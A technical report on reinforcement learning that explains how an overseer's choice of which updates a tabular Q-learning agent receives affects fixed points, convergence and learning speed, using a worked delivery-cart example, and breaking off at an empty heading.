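# What an agent learns when an overseer chooses which updates it receives

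## The setting: learning from updates that someone else selects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of its methods keep a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, and revise one entry at a time as the agent gains experience. The agent doesn't always control which entries are revised. For example, a teacher may set the exercises, or an engineer may filter the log from which a program learns. We call the person or system that decides which updates the agent receives, and how often, the overseer. Asynchronous stochastic approximation is the mathematics of learning when some entries are updated more often than others. It gives conditions under which the agent reaches the same estimates whatever the overseer's schedule, and it also covers cases where the agent reaches different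 estimates or its estimates never settle.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a learner can get data. With a simulator, the learner can request a sample of any action in any situation. In online learning, it sees only the results of its own actions, and in offline learning, it works from a fixed log of data from earlier behaviour. An overseer can intervene in all three settings, by refusing some simulator requests, dropping part of the online interaction before the learner learns from it, or editing the offline log.

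Updates can also be uneven without an overseer, because an agent moving through its environment visits some situations far more often than others. The analysis in *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) has to compensate for this. In this report, *skew* means a deliberate departure from equal update frequencies, where an update frequency is the long-run share of all updates that goes to a given entry or kind of data.

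### States, values and the greedy policy

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states $s$, a finite set of actions $a$, an average reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that these quantities depend only on the current state and action. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$ is the discount factor, so later rewards count for less.

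A state together with an action is a pair, and a tabular agent stores one value for each pair. Take a delivery cart with two states, depot and street, and $\gamma = 0.5$:

| Pair | Reward | Next state | Starting estimate | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot, wait | 1 | depot | 2 | 3 |
| depot, drive | 0 | street | 1 | 4 |
| street, deliver | 12 or 0, equally likely | depot | 3 | 8 |
| street, return | 0 | depot | 1 | 2 |

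Deliveries pay 12 when the customer is at home and nothing otherwise, so 6 on average.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a pair under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy these values satisfy

$$q_*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b q_*(s',b).$$

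In words, the value of a pair is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The last column of the table satisfies this equation: driving has value $0 + 0.5 \times 8 = 4$, and delivering has value $6 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$. Zhang (2025) notes in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* that the optimal values are the equation's only solution, so no other column would satisfy it.

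In each state, the greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. With the optimal values in the table, the cart drives out and delivers, although waiting gives a larger immediate reward. Only the order of the estimates within a state affects behaviour. At the depot the two optimal values are 1 apart, so the cart still chooses correctly if each estimate is off by less than 0.5. An agent can therefore have the right policy even when its values are wrong, and an overseer who cares about behaviour has to check both.

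### One update

Q-learning is the best-known method for finding the optimal values without knowing the rewards or probabilities beforehand. Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved in detail that it converges. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, observes a reward $R$ and a next state $s'$, and changes one entry of its table $Q$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[R + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

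The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which is the new evidence about the pair's value. The step size $\alpha$ sets what fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the target each update closes.

Suppose the cart has the starting estimates in the table and drives from the depot to the street. It receives a reward of 0, and the best estimate in the street is 3, so the target is $0 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. The old estimate is 1, so with a step size of 0.5, the new estimate is $1 + 0.5 \times (1.5 - 1) = 1.25$. The other three entries don't change.

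The target contains another entry of the table, so withholding updates in one place can change what the agent does in another. While the estimate for delivering stays at 3, updates to driving cannot raise the estimate for driving above 1.5. Suppose the overseer blocks every update for delivering, which happens in the street. The estimates for waiting and returning already match their targets, the estimate for driving rises gradually to 1.5, and learning stops. The agent's limit policy, the behaviour it ends with once its estimates have settled, is to wait in the depot for ever, which is worth 2 when 4 was available.

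Watkins and Dayan rule this out by requiring that every state-action pair receive infinitely many updates. They acknowledge that this condition may look strong, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one, given the other conditions of their theorem. But an update need not begin in the state where the previous one ended, so an overseer can split the agent's experience into single steps and present them in a different order.

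### Solving equations from noisy samples

Q-learning is a form of stochastic approximation, a general procedure that dates from 1951. Vidyasagar (2025), in *Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization and Reinforcement Learning*, describes its original purpose as solving an equation $f(\theta)=0$ when only noisy measurements of $f$ are available. The solver starts from a guess $\theta$, measures $f(\theta)$ plus noise, moves the guess by $\alpha$ times the measurement, and repeats. If the noise averages to zero, the errors tend to cancel over many small moves, while the movement towards the solution accumulates.

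For the cart, the unknown is the whole table and the equation is the one for $q_*$ above. The delivery entry starts at an estimate of 3. If the customer is at home, the target is $12 + 0.5 \times 2 = 13$, and if not, it is 1. The second case moves the estimate down, away from its correct value of 8. On average the target is 7, which is 4 above the estimate. The expected update is this average gap times the step size, which is the average change an update makes to the estimate. A fixed point is a set of estimates at which every expected update is zero.

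The classical procedure updates every entry at every step. *Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Karandikar and Vidyasagar, 2023) calls this synchronous and traces the phrase "asynchronous stochastic approximation", for updating only one entry at a time, to *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994). More recent formulations allow any group of entries to change together. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2024), some mechanism picks a non-empty subset of entries to update at each step, and the rest keep their values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this mechanism is the agent's own path through the states. An overseer either replaces that mechanism or filters its selections.

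### The Robbins-Monro conditions

How large should the steps be? Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who introduced stochastic approximation, gave the two conditions that most convergence proofs still use:

$$\sum_{n} \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_{n} \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first lets the estimate travel as far as it needs to. Take $\alpha_n = 1/(n+1)^2$, whose sum is finite, and suppose that the data are perfect and the target never moves. Each update multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha_n$, and the product of all those factors is exactly one half. After infinitely many perfect observations the estimate has covered half the distance and stays there. (A frozen value is an estimate that stops short in this way.)

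The second condition makes the noise die out. Suppose an agent estimates only the average delivery reward, 6, with a constant step size of 0.1. The steps sum to infinity, but so do their squares, which violates the second condition. The estimate soon gets near 6 and then keeps fluctuating around it, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, because each new reward of 12 or 0 still moves it a tenth of the way toward that reward. Engineers often accept this because a constant step also lets the agent follow a changing environment. The choice $\alpha_n = 1/n$ meets both conditions and gives the plain average of all rewards so far.

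With asynchronous updates, Watkins and Dayan impose both conditions on each pair separately, counting only the steps that the pair receives. The overseer's schedule therefore affects whether the conditions hold, since an update that never happens adds nothing to the sum. An own-count step size shrinks with the number of updates that its pair has received, so infinitely many updates are enough to satisfy the first condition. A shared step size shrinks with the total number of updates across all pairs, so the steps may be tiny by the time a neglected pair is updated. Zhang, whose proof that Q-learning converges has passed a line-by-line check in the proof-verification language Lean, used shared steps, reasoning that practitioners rarely keep separate counts. Zhang notes that with own-count steps, convergence would follow easily from Dvoretzky's theorem, a 1955 result on stochastic approximation.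 With shared steps, that route also needs a proof that the steps for each pair still sum to infinity, which is true under moderate assumptions but hard to formalize. Zhang's proof takes a different route.

### Five ways to skew the updates

An overseer can interfere with updates in at least five ways, and a driving instructor with a learner supplies an example of each.

The simplest kind of selection is by pair. For example, a driving instructor books eight lessons on roundabouts for every lesson on the motorway. The instructor chooses how often the learner practises each, but the outcome of each attempt still depends on the traffic.

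Selection by outcome, or outcome-dependent selection, means keeping or discarding an update according to what happened after the action. For example, the instructor films every overtaking manoeuvre but reviews only the ones that ended well. Tsitsiklis's assumptions separate this precisely from selection by pair. The choice of which entry to update may depend on the entire past, but not on noise that has yet to occur. Booking lessons meets this condition, but editing the film violates it because the remaining samples no longer average to the truth.

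An overseer can also make some updates increasingly rare. For example, the learner might practise emergency stops after one week, then after two more, then four, then eight, and so on. It still gets infinitely many of these updates, but their share of all updates falls towards zero. That is too little for some methods. Yu and colleagues, who study agents that maximise their long-run average reward, assume that every entry keeps at least some fixed positive share of the updates.

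An overseer can also skew the updates in response to the agent's current policy, as when a driving instructor schedules the main road whenever the learner starts to favour the quiet back road. The data and the estimates then depend on each other. Tsitsiklis observed that Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly assumed step sizes fixed in advance, which excludes such feedback, and gave a proof that permits it. Discounted Q-learning therefore still converges when the selection reacts to the policy, as long as every pair's steps meet the conditions above. Other learning methods tolerate this feedback less well.

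Finally, the overseer can override the actions that generate the data, as when a driving instructor uses a second brake pedal before the learner reacts. The effect on what the learner learns depends on the learning rule. Singh et al. distinguish off-policy algorithms, which may update on actions other than the ones executed, from on-policy algorithms, which learn strictly from the experience of carrying out some policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the best next action, regardless of who actually chooses it. An on-policy learner may instead include the effect of the instructor's braking in its estimate of the value of driving fast.

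Real overseers will often mix these. An instructor who brakes early also keeps the learner out of skids, which makes skids rare in the data and so creates an unplanned skew by pair.

### Three questions about the result

It is easy to say that skewed data "change what the agent learns" and to mean any of three different things.

The overseer's selection can change where the fixed points are. Under honest sampling, the cart has a single fixed point, given in the last column of the table. If the overseer discards every successful delivery, the remaining deliveries have reward 0 and the equations have a different solution, in which waiting is worth 2, driving 0.5 and delivering 1. The agent learns perfectly from the data it receives, and so it stays in the depot.

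Learning may not reach a fixed point even when one exists. Suppose an agent has one estimate $\theta$ and a target that always equals $2\theta$. Zero is a fixed point, but each update multiplies any other estimate by $1+\alpha$ and moves it further from zero. Karandikar and Vidyasagar therefore ask first whether the estimates stay bounded and only then whether they converge. In discounted Q-learning, the estimates do both because the equation is a contraction, a map that brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor.

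An overseer can also greatly affect how long learning takes, even when it cannot change what the agent learns in the limit. Chen and colleagues note that early convergence theory let the number of samples go to infinity with everything else held constant, which gives little guidance on how much data a learner needs. They instead use sample complexity, the smallest number of samples that brings the error below a chosen threshold with high probability. With the starting estimates above, the cart keeps waiting until delivery updates have raised the street's best estimate above 4, because driving cannot look better than waiting before then. If one update in a thousand concerns a delivery, the cart may stay in the depot for thousands of updates, although its limit policy is to drive.

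## How update frequency and step size combine

An estimate moves faster when the agent updates it more often or when each update closes more of the gap between the estimate and its target. The product of update frequency and step size is the entry's effective rate, the speed at which its estimate moves. An entry that receives one update in ten with a step size of 0.09 has the same effective rate as an entry that receives nine in ten with a step size of 0.01. An overseer controls the frequency, but the agent's step-size rule determines how much of a skew in frequency remains in the effective rate, and one common rule removes the skew entirely.

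### From single updates to a differential equation

Let $x$ be the table of estimates and $h_i(x)$ the average gap between the target for entry $i$ and its current estimate. At the cart's starting estimates, the gap is 4 for delivering, 0.5 for driving and zero for the other two pairs. Suppose the agent makes 100 updates with a step size of 0.001, 90 of them to driving and 10 to delivering. These updates barely change the table, so the gaps stay about the same. The estimate for driving rises by about $90 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.045$, and the estimate for delivering rises by about $10 \times 0.001 \times 4 = 0.04$.

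Each delivery also adds noise, because its target lies 6 above or below the average. Over ten deliveries the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.019, roughly half the movement. With steps a hundred times smaller and a hundred times as many updates, the movement is the same and the noise is a tenth as large. As the steps shrink, then, the path of the estimates approaches a smooth curve that solves

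$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \lambda_i(t)\,h_i(x), \qquad i = 1,\dots,d,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\lambda_i(t)$ is the effective rate of entry $i$.

Studying a noisy learner through such an equation is called the ODE (ordinary differential equation) method. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions*, Perkins and Leslie (2011) credit the original idea to Ljung. They credit the asynchronous version, which has a separate rate for each entry, to Vivek Borkar, whose main paper on it is *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximations*. Each update advances the time $t$ in the equation by an amount proportional to the current step size, so smaller steps advance it less. Multiplying all the rates by a common factor changes only how fast the estimates move along their path, whose shape depends on the ratios between the rates.

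### A 90/10 split under three step-size rules

Suppose entry $i$ receives a constant share $p_i$ of all updates. If every entry uses the same step size $\alpha_n$ at the $n$th update, the effective rate for entry $i$ is $p_i\alpha_n$. The rates are therefore proportional to the update frequencies, and a 90/10 split gives a ratio of 9 to 1.

Now take an own-count step size $k^{-a}$, where $k$ is the number of updates that the entry itself has received. After $n$ updates in total, $k$ is about $p_i n$, so the effective rate is

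$$p_i \times (p_i n)^{-a} = p_i^{\,1-a}\, n^{-a}.$$

The factor $n^{-a}$ is common to all entries, so the rates are proportional to $p_i^{1-a}$. A neglected entry has a lower count and so takes larger steps, which make up for part of the neglect when $a$ is between 0 and 1 and all of it when $a = 1$. After 10,000 updates, the numbers are as follows.

| Step-size rule | Step, 90% entry | Step, 10% entry | Effective rate, 90% entry | Effective rate, 10% entry | Ratio |
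|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, $1/n$ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 9 to 1 |
| Own-count, $k^{-0.6}$ | 0.0042 | 0.0158 | 0.0038 | 0.0016 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Own-count, $1/k$ | 0.00011 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 to 1 |

Karandikar and Vidyasagar call the shared rule a "global clock" and the own-count rule a "local clock". They show that the choice affects how many assumptions a convergence proof needs. For example, temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy, converges with a local clock if the step sizes meet the Robbins-Monro conditions and the agent can get from any state to any other. With a global clock, they also require that the step sizes never increase.

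The two rules differ far more in speed. If an entry has a fixed target and no noise, its error shrinks like $n^{-p_i}$ with a shared step of $1/n$. The 90% entry halves its error each time the total number of updates grows by a factor of about 2.2, while the 10% entry needs a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. With own-count steps of $1/k$, both entries halve their error each time the total doubles.

An agent with a shared step can take larger steps to make up for infrequent updates. *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and $Q$-Learning* (2020) uses steps of $c/(n+n_0)$, where $c$ is at least $2/(\sigma(1-\gamma))$ and $\sigma$ can be read as the fraction of updates that each entry receives. Without that scaling, the guarantee deteriorates exponentially as the discount factor approaches 1. The paper calls the result "similar in spirit" to using a step based on each entry's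 own update count. That is true of how fast the rarest entry learns, but larger shared steps don't correct the imbalance between entries. Multiplying every step by ten speeds up an entry that receives 10% of updates and one that receives 90% by the same factor, so the ratio between their speeds is still 9 to 1.

*From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) explains that a step size of $1/k$ cancels the skew exactly because it is a hidden form of importance sampling, which reweights data from one distribution to stand in for data from another. Under a shared step, a random update falls on entry $i$ with probability $p_i$, so the entry's average movement includes a factor of $p_i$. Dividing the step by $p_i$ would remove this factor. The agent doesn't need to know $p_i$, or even that the overseer has skewed the updates, because it can use the share $k/n$ of updates that have fallen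 on the entry so far. Dividing a shared step of $1/n$ by $k/n$ gives $1/k$.

Dividing by the observed share should also work for steps that shrink more slowly. A step of $n^{-a}$ becomes $n^{1-a}/k$, which depends on both counts and restores the 1 to 1 ratio in the 90/10 example for any $a$. For average-reward agents, *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* supports this with simulations and leaves the proof to future work.

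Entries that move at the same average rate can differ in accuracy. Suppose two entries both estimate the average delivery reward with steps of $1/k$, and 10,000 updates are split 90/10 between them. The first averages 9,000 rewards, with a standard error of 0.06, and the second averages 1,000, with a standard error of 0.19. An overseer who withholds data for one entry therefore makes its estimate noisier but doesn't slow its average movement relative to the others.

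### Constant step sizes

A constant step size is the case $a = 0$. The step doesn't depend on any count, so the shared and own-count rules are identical and the full 9 to 1 skew remains. But the skew slows learning less than it does under a shared $1/n$, because the steps don't shrink between updates to the neglected entry. With a step of 0.01 and a fixed target, the 90% entry halves its error about every 77 updates in total and the 10% entry about every 690. This ninefold difference in speed stays the same as learning continues.

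The estimates keep fluctuating. With a fixed target, the size of the fluctuations depends on the step size and is the same whether the agent updates daily or once a year. In the earlier example of the average delivery reward, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the standard deviation from about 1.4 to about 0.13.

*Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) bounds the number of updates ordinary Q-learning needs to bring every estimate in the table within $\varepsilon$ of its optimal value with high probability. The bound uses a constant step size proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. Its main term grows like $1/(\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest update frequency of any state-action pair. Cutting the rarest pair's share of updates from 10% to 1% therefore makes that term about ten times larger.

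An agent could also correct a constant step for frequency by dividing it by each entry's observed share of updates. In the 90/10 example, a base step of 0.01 becomes about 0.011 for the frequent entry and 0.1 for the rare one. The effective rates are then equal, but the rare entry fluctuates about three times as much as the frequent one for as long as the agent learns. With $1/k$ steps, the fluctuations in both entries eventually die out.

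### Borkar's conditions

The calculations so far assume that every entry's share is constant. In real schedules the shares vary, and Borkar found conditions under which this variation makes no difference in the limit. Yu and colleagues use a version of these conditions in their work on average reward. Let $\nu(n,i)$ be the number of updates that entry $i$ has received among the first $n$. There are two conditions on the schedule.

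1. Every entry keeps a positive share: in the long run $\nu(n,i)/n$ stays above some fixed $\Delta > 0$.
2. The accumulated steps of any two entries have a limiting ratio. Start at update $n$ and let $N$ be the update at which $\alpha_n + \alpha_{n+1} + \dots + \alpha_N$ first reaches a chosen amount $x$. For every $x$ and every pair of entries $i$ and $j$, this limit must exist:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{\sum_{k=\nu(n,i)}^{\nu(N,i)}\alpha_k}{\sum_{k=\nu(n,j)}^{\nu(N,j)}\alpha_k}.$$

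The agent uses own-count steps, and these must meet the Robbins-Monro conditions. From some point on they must also never increase, and the step at any fixed fraction of the way to $n$ may exceed the step at $n$ by at most a constant factor. The most restrictive requirement concerns their running total. For every fraction $y$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{\sum_{k \le yn} \alpha_k}{\sum_{k \le n} \alpha_k} \longrightarrow 1,$$

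and the convergence must be uniform over fractions bounded away from zero. In other words, the first tenth of a long run of updates must contribute almost as much total step as the whole run.

For step sizes of $1/k$, the sum up to $n$ grows like $\ln n$. The share supplied by the first $yn$ updates therefore behaves like $\ln(yn)/\ln n$, which tends to 1 because $\ln y$ is a constant. For $1/(k\ln k)$, the sum grows like $\ln\ln n$, so the share is even less sensitive to $y$. For $k^{-a}$ with $a<1$, the sum grows like $n^{1-a}$, and the share tends to $y^{1-a}$, which is less than 1. With $a = 0.6$, the first half of the updates supplies only about 76% of the total, however long the run.

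After a million updates split 90/10, step sizes of $1/k$ add up to about 14.3 and 12.1. If the split stays the same, both totals keep growing but their difference stays near $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so their ratio tends to 1. With step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$, the totals are about 600 and 248, and their ratio stays near 2.4.

Steps of the form $1/k^a$ with $a < 1$ do not meet the step-size conditions. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, point out that $\ln k/k$ does, although it is also larger than $1/k$. In the 90/10 example, this step's effective rates are still 1.3 to 1 after 10,000 updates, and they even out only as fast as the ratio of the logarithms of the two counts approaches 1.

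The second schedule condition only demands that a limit exist, but the limit can have only one value. In Yu, Wan and Sutton (2023), in *A Note on Stability in Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation without Communication Delays*, the proof adapts an argument of Borkar's that uses L'Hôpital's rule. The idea is that if one entry kept accumulating $c$ times as much step as another in every late window, its running total would also end up $c$ times as large. The condition on running totals rules this out unless $c = 1$, since each entry has received at least a fixed fraction of the updates. All entries therefore finish with equal rates. If the clock advances by the sum of all the steps taken, the limiting equation is

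$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\,h(x).$$

This is the same path that an agent updating its whole table at once would follow, but at $1/d$ of the speed. Yu and colleagues call this arrangement "partial asynchrony", in which the updates are uneven from moment to moment but match a synchronous scheme on average.

Whether a schedule meets the second condition depends on the step size. With a step size of $1/k$, it does if the update frequencies converge to positive limits, as they do when the selection eventually follows a fixed Markov chain that can reach every entry. Shares that stay positive without converging are not enough. Suppose an overseer gives entry A 90% of the updates from the 1,000th to the 2,000th, then gives entry B 90% until the 4,000th, then A until the 8,000th, and so on. Each entry's share of all updates so far eventually swings between about 37% and 63%. With $1/k$ steps, the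 favoured entry's step sizes in each phase add up to more than eight times the other's. The favoured entry changes every phase, so the ratio of A's total to B's has no limit.

Yu and colleagues note that positive shares are always enough with steps of $1/(k\ln k)$, because the windows over which these steps add up are so long. Starting from update 1,000, steps of $1/n$ add up to 1 by about update 2,700, within the second phase of the alternating schedule. Steps of $1/(n\ln n)$ take until about update 140 million, by which time the overseer has changed favourites some seventeen times and the imbalances have largely evened out. However, learning with these steps is extremely slow. The larger step $\ln k/k$ takes only until about update 1,150, and its condition is correspondingly stricter, since the frequencies must converge faster than $1/\ln n$ shrinks.

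Under these conditions, a skew in the overseer's choices has no lasting effect on the direction of learning. An agent with steps of $k^{-0.6}$ doesn't meet them, so the 2.4 to 1 ratio persists, and a proof has to deal with unequal rates rather than reduce the problem to a synchronous one. The agent's estimates don't necessarily diverge or go wrong as a result.

### Rates that drift or react to the agent

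The rates may also depend on what the agent has learned, as when the driving instructor reacts to the learner's preference for the back road. In that case, nobody can write down $\lambda_i(t)$ in advance.

Perkins and Leslie avoid having to know the rates. They measure each step relative to the largest step in use at that moment, and prove that each entry's relative rate, averaged over a stretch of clock time, eventually stays between some $\varepsilon > 0$ and 1. They then allow every rate in that range at once:

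$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} \in \{\lambda_i h_i(x) : \varepsilon \le \lambda_i \le 1\}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,d.$$

This is a differential inclusion, which gives a set of permitted velocities at each point instead of the single velocity a differential equation gives. At the cart's starting estimates with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate for driving must rise, at any speed from 0.05 to 0.5, and the estimate for delivering must rise at any speed from 0.4 to 4.

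Their main theorem states that the estimates eventually follow the permitted paths, with an error that vanishes over any fixed stretch of clock time. If a single set attracts every permitted path, the estimates converge to that set. One can then prove convergence by checking the worst case over all rates in the range. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along every permitted path until the path reaches the set. The proof doesn't require the value of $\varepsilon$ if the argument works for every positive $\varepsilon$.

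The theorem assumes that the estimates stay bounded but doesn't need Borkar's requirement on running totals, so it allows step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$. If the noise is bounded, as it is for the cart's delivery rewards, the theorem also allows $k^{-0.3}$, even though the squares of those step sizes sum to infinity.

The assumptions about the overseer are stricter. The chance of choosing an entry next may depend only on the current estimates and on which entries were just updated. These chances must vary smoothly with the estimates, and every entry must remain reachable whatever the estimates are. An instructor who shifts the timetable gradually as the learner's preference changes meets these assumptions, but one who rewrites the whole timetable as soon as one road's estimate overtakes the other's does not. The overseer with ever longer phases also fails to meet them, because its choices depend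 on the date.

Perkins and Leslie apply the method to an agent with two tables, one for action values and one for its policy. Both use own-count steps, but the policy's steps shrink faster, so the ratio of policy steps to value steps tends to zero. This imbalance is deliberate, and it means the action values have practically settled for the current policy before the policy changes much. The agent mostly follows its current policy and tries every action with some minimum probability, so the data it receives depend on what it has learned. Even so, the policy converges to an optimal one. Their Lyapunov function is the difference in value between an optimal policy and the current one, summed over all states. It decreases whatever rates the individual states have, provided they are positive.

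Inclusions are also useful here because the policy table moves towards the action with the highest estimated value, and that action can change abruptly when two estimates cross. An ordinary differential equation with a smooth right-hand side cannot represent the jump, but an inclusion can permit both directions at the crossing point. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses an inclusion for an agent that learns on the fast clock how safe its current policy is, and on the slow clock how well it can do its task within those safety limits. The main proof covers the case where every entry is updated at each step, and an appendix covers the asynchronous case.

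### Fixed points under unequal rates

At a fixed point where every entry's expected update is zero, each gap $h_i(x)$ is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any rate. Conversely, if all the rates are positive and no entry is moving, every gap must be zero. So a ratio of 9 to 1, a ratio of 2.4 to 1 and a schedule that reacts to the agent neither move these fixed points nor create new ones.

Unequal rates leave the fixed point unchanged only if every rate stays positive, since an entry whose rate falls to zero can stop changing before it gets there. Each gap must also be zero at the fixed point. If the agent instead settles where non-zero gaps balance each other, changing their weights moves the point where it settles. Even when the fixed point doesn't move, unequal rates change the path of the estimates, and in some problems the estimates no longer converge to a fixed point that attracts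 them under equal rates.

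## Discounted Q-learning: the same limit unless updates become too rare

Unequal rates can make learning diverge even with only two entries. Suppose the target for $x_1$ is $2x_1 - 2x_2$ and the target for $x_2$ is $2x_1 - x_2$. The fixed point is zero, and with equal rates and small steps both estimates spiral in towards it. If $x_1$ moves nine times as fast as $x_2$, they spiral outwards, because the target for $x_1$ pulls $x_1$ away from zero and the correction through $x_2$ is too slow to bring it back.

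This cannot happen in discounted Q-learning. In the target for any pair, the estimates have a total weight of $\gamma$, which is less than 1, whereas the weights in the example above add up to 4 and 3, ignoring signs. An overseer can speed up or slow down the updates to any entry, but this doesn't change the weights. Tsitsiklis proved on this basis that Q-learning reaches the optimal values under any schedule where each pair's own steps meet the Robbins-Monro conditions. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) did so at about the same time in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*.

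### The Bellman map shrinks the largest error

Let $F(Q)$ be the table of average targets for an agent whose estimates are $Q$:

$$F(Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b Q(s',b).$$

This is the Bellman map, and the optimal values are its only fixed point. The maximum norm $\|Q-Q'\|_\infty$ measures the distance between two tables by the largest difference in any single entry. Suppose this distance is $M$. In every state, the best estimates in the two tables then differ by at most $M$, and so do their averages over next states. The rewards cancel, and discounting multiplies what is left by $\gamma$. Therefore

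$$\|F(Q)-F(Q')\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q-Q'\|_\infty .$$

When one of the two tables holds the optimal values, the inequality limits the error in every average target to at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the current table. The cart's starting estimates are off by 1 for waiting, 3 for driving, 5 for delivering and 1 for returning. Its average targets are off by 1, 2.5, 1 and 1, and none of these exceeds 2.5, half the largest starting error.

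The choice of norm matters because the agent changes one entry at a time. The tables whose largest error is at most $D$ form a box centred on the optimal values, with half-width $D$ for every entry. If the table is in the box and one entry moves towards a target inside it, the table stays in the box, whatever the values of the other entries. Tsitsiklis notes that the classical proofs relied on a smooth measure of distance, such as Euclidean distance, and that the Bellman map does not necessarily shrink distances measured that way.

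### From one box to the next

Tsitsiklis first shows that the estimates stay bounded, so some box contains them from the start. Let $D$ be its half-width. Every average target then has an error of at most $\gamma D$. Take one entry, and let $Y$ be a bound on its error, leaving out the noise. An update with step size $\alpha$ changes the bound to

$$Y \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Y + \alpha\,\gamma D .$$

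The entry's step sizes sum to infinity, so $Y$ falls from $D$ towards $\gamma D$. Their squares have a finite sum, so the accumulated noise dies out. After some finite time, the entry's error stays below $\gamma(1+2\varepsilon)D$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. One $\varepsilon$ allows for the remaining noise and the other for the distance $Y$ still has to fall. The same holds for every other entry, though possibly much later. Once every entry's error stays below this bound, the argument repeats with the smaller bound in place of $D$.

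For the cart, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each box is 0.6 times the size of the one before. The first box has a half-width of 5, and five boxes later the half-width is 0.39, small enough for the cart to choose correctly at the depot. If the overseer blocks every delivery update, as in the earlier example, the error for delivering stays at 5 and the table never enters the second box.

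The schedule affects only how long the estimates take to enter each box. Tsitsiklis points out that a proof based on a differential equation would need a well-defined average update frequency for every pair. This proof doesn't, so the overseer who broke Borkar's second condition for steps of $1/k$ by switching favourites in ever longer phases cannot change the limit here. The targets may even use outdated estimates, as long as the agent eventually stops using each old value.

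Jaakkola and colleagues work directly with the table's error. They require that the average target error, given the history, be at most $\gamma$ times the current largest error, and that the noise variance grow no faster than the square of that largest error. They extend Dvoretzky's theorem to the maximum norm. Their theorem also covers temporal-difference learning, and both proofs cover some undiscounted problems, such as those where every policy eventually reaches a final state with zero reward.

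### What skew does to the speed

The overseer's frequencies reappear when one asks how fast the largest error shrinks. Suppose pair $i$ receives a share $p_i$ of the updates. With a step size of 1, a random update moves that entry to its target with probability $p_i$ and otherwise leaves it alone, so its expected new value is

$$\bar F(Q)_i = (1-p_i)\,Q_i + p_i\,F(Q)_i .$$

The first term keeps a fraction $1-p_i$ of the old error, and the second adds at most $\gamma p_i$ times the largest error in the table. The total is at most $1-(1-\gamma)p_i$ times the largest error. The rarest pair has the largest such factor, so the whole map $\bar F$ is a contraction with factor

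$$1-(1-\gamma)\,p_{\min}.$$

In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) prove this and show that the optimal values are the only fixed point of $\bar F$ for every set of positive frequencies. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* uses the same two facts to explain why discounted Q-learning doesn't need own-count steps to reach the right values.

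If the cart's four pairs share the updates equally, the factor is 0.875, and about five applications of $\bar F$ are enough to halve the largest error. If the rarest pair receives 1% of the updates, the factor is 0.995, and it takes about 138 applications to guarantee the same reduction. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same 1% share gives a factor of 0.9999, and the number of applications rises to about 6,900.

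These figures are worst cases, and they don't depend on which pair is rare. Suppose the cart uses a constant step size of 0.01. On its average path from the starting estimates, driving overtakes waiting after about 470 updates if all four pairs get equal shares. If delivering receives one update in a thousand and the other three pairs share the rest, it takes about 29,000. If returning is the rare pair instead, it takes only about 350, even though the contraction factor is the same. Returning is never the best action in the street, so its estimate doesn't enter any target, and the updates it loses go to pairs that matter.

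An agent can also create the skew by choosing its own actions. Nanda and Chen study an agent that picks an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise favours actions with high estimates. They assume only that some policy can get from any state to any other. The number of updates needed for an average error of $\xi$ grows like $1/\xi^2$, apart from logarithms, as it does under a fixed schedule. But their guaranteed rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^r$, where $r$ is roughly the number of steps it may take to get from one state to another. If $r$ is 5, halving $\varepsilon$ cuts the guaranteed rate by a factor of 32, because the agent may have to make five exploratory moves in a row.

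### How many updates are enough

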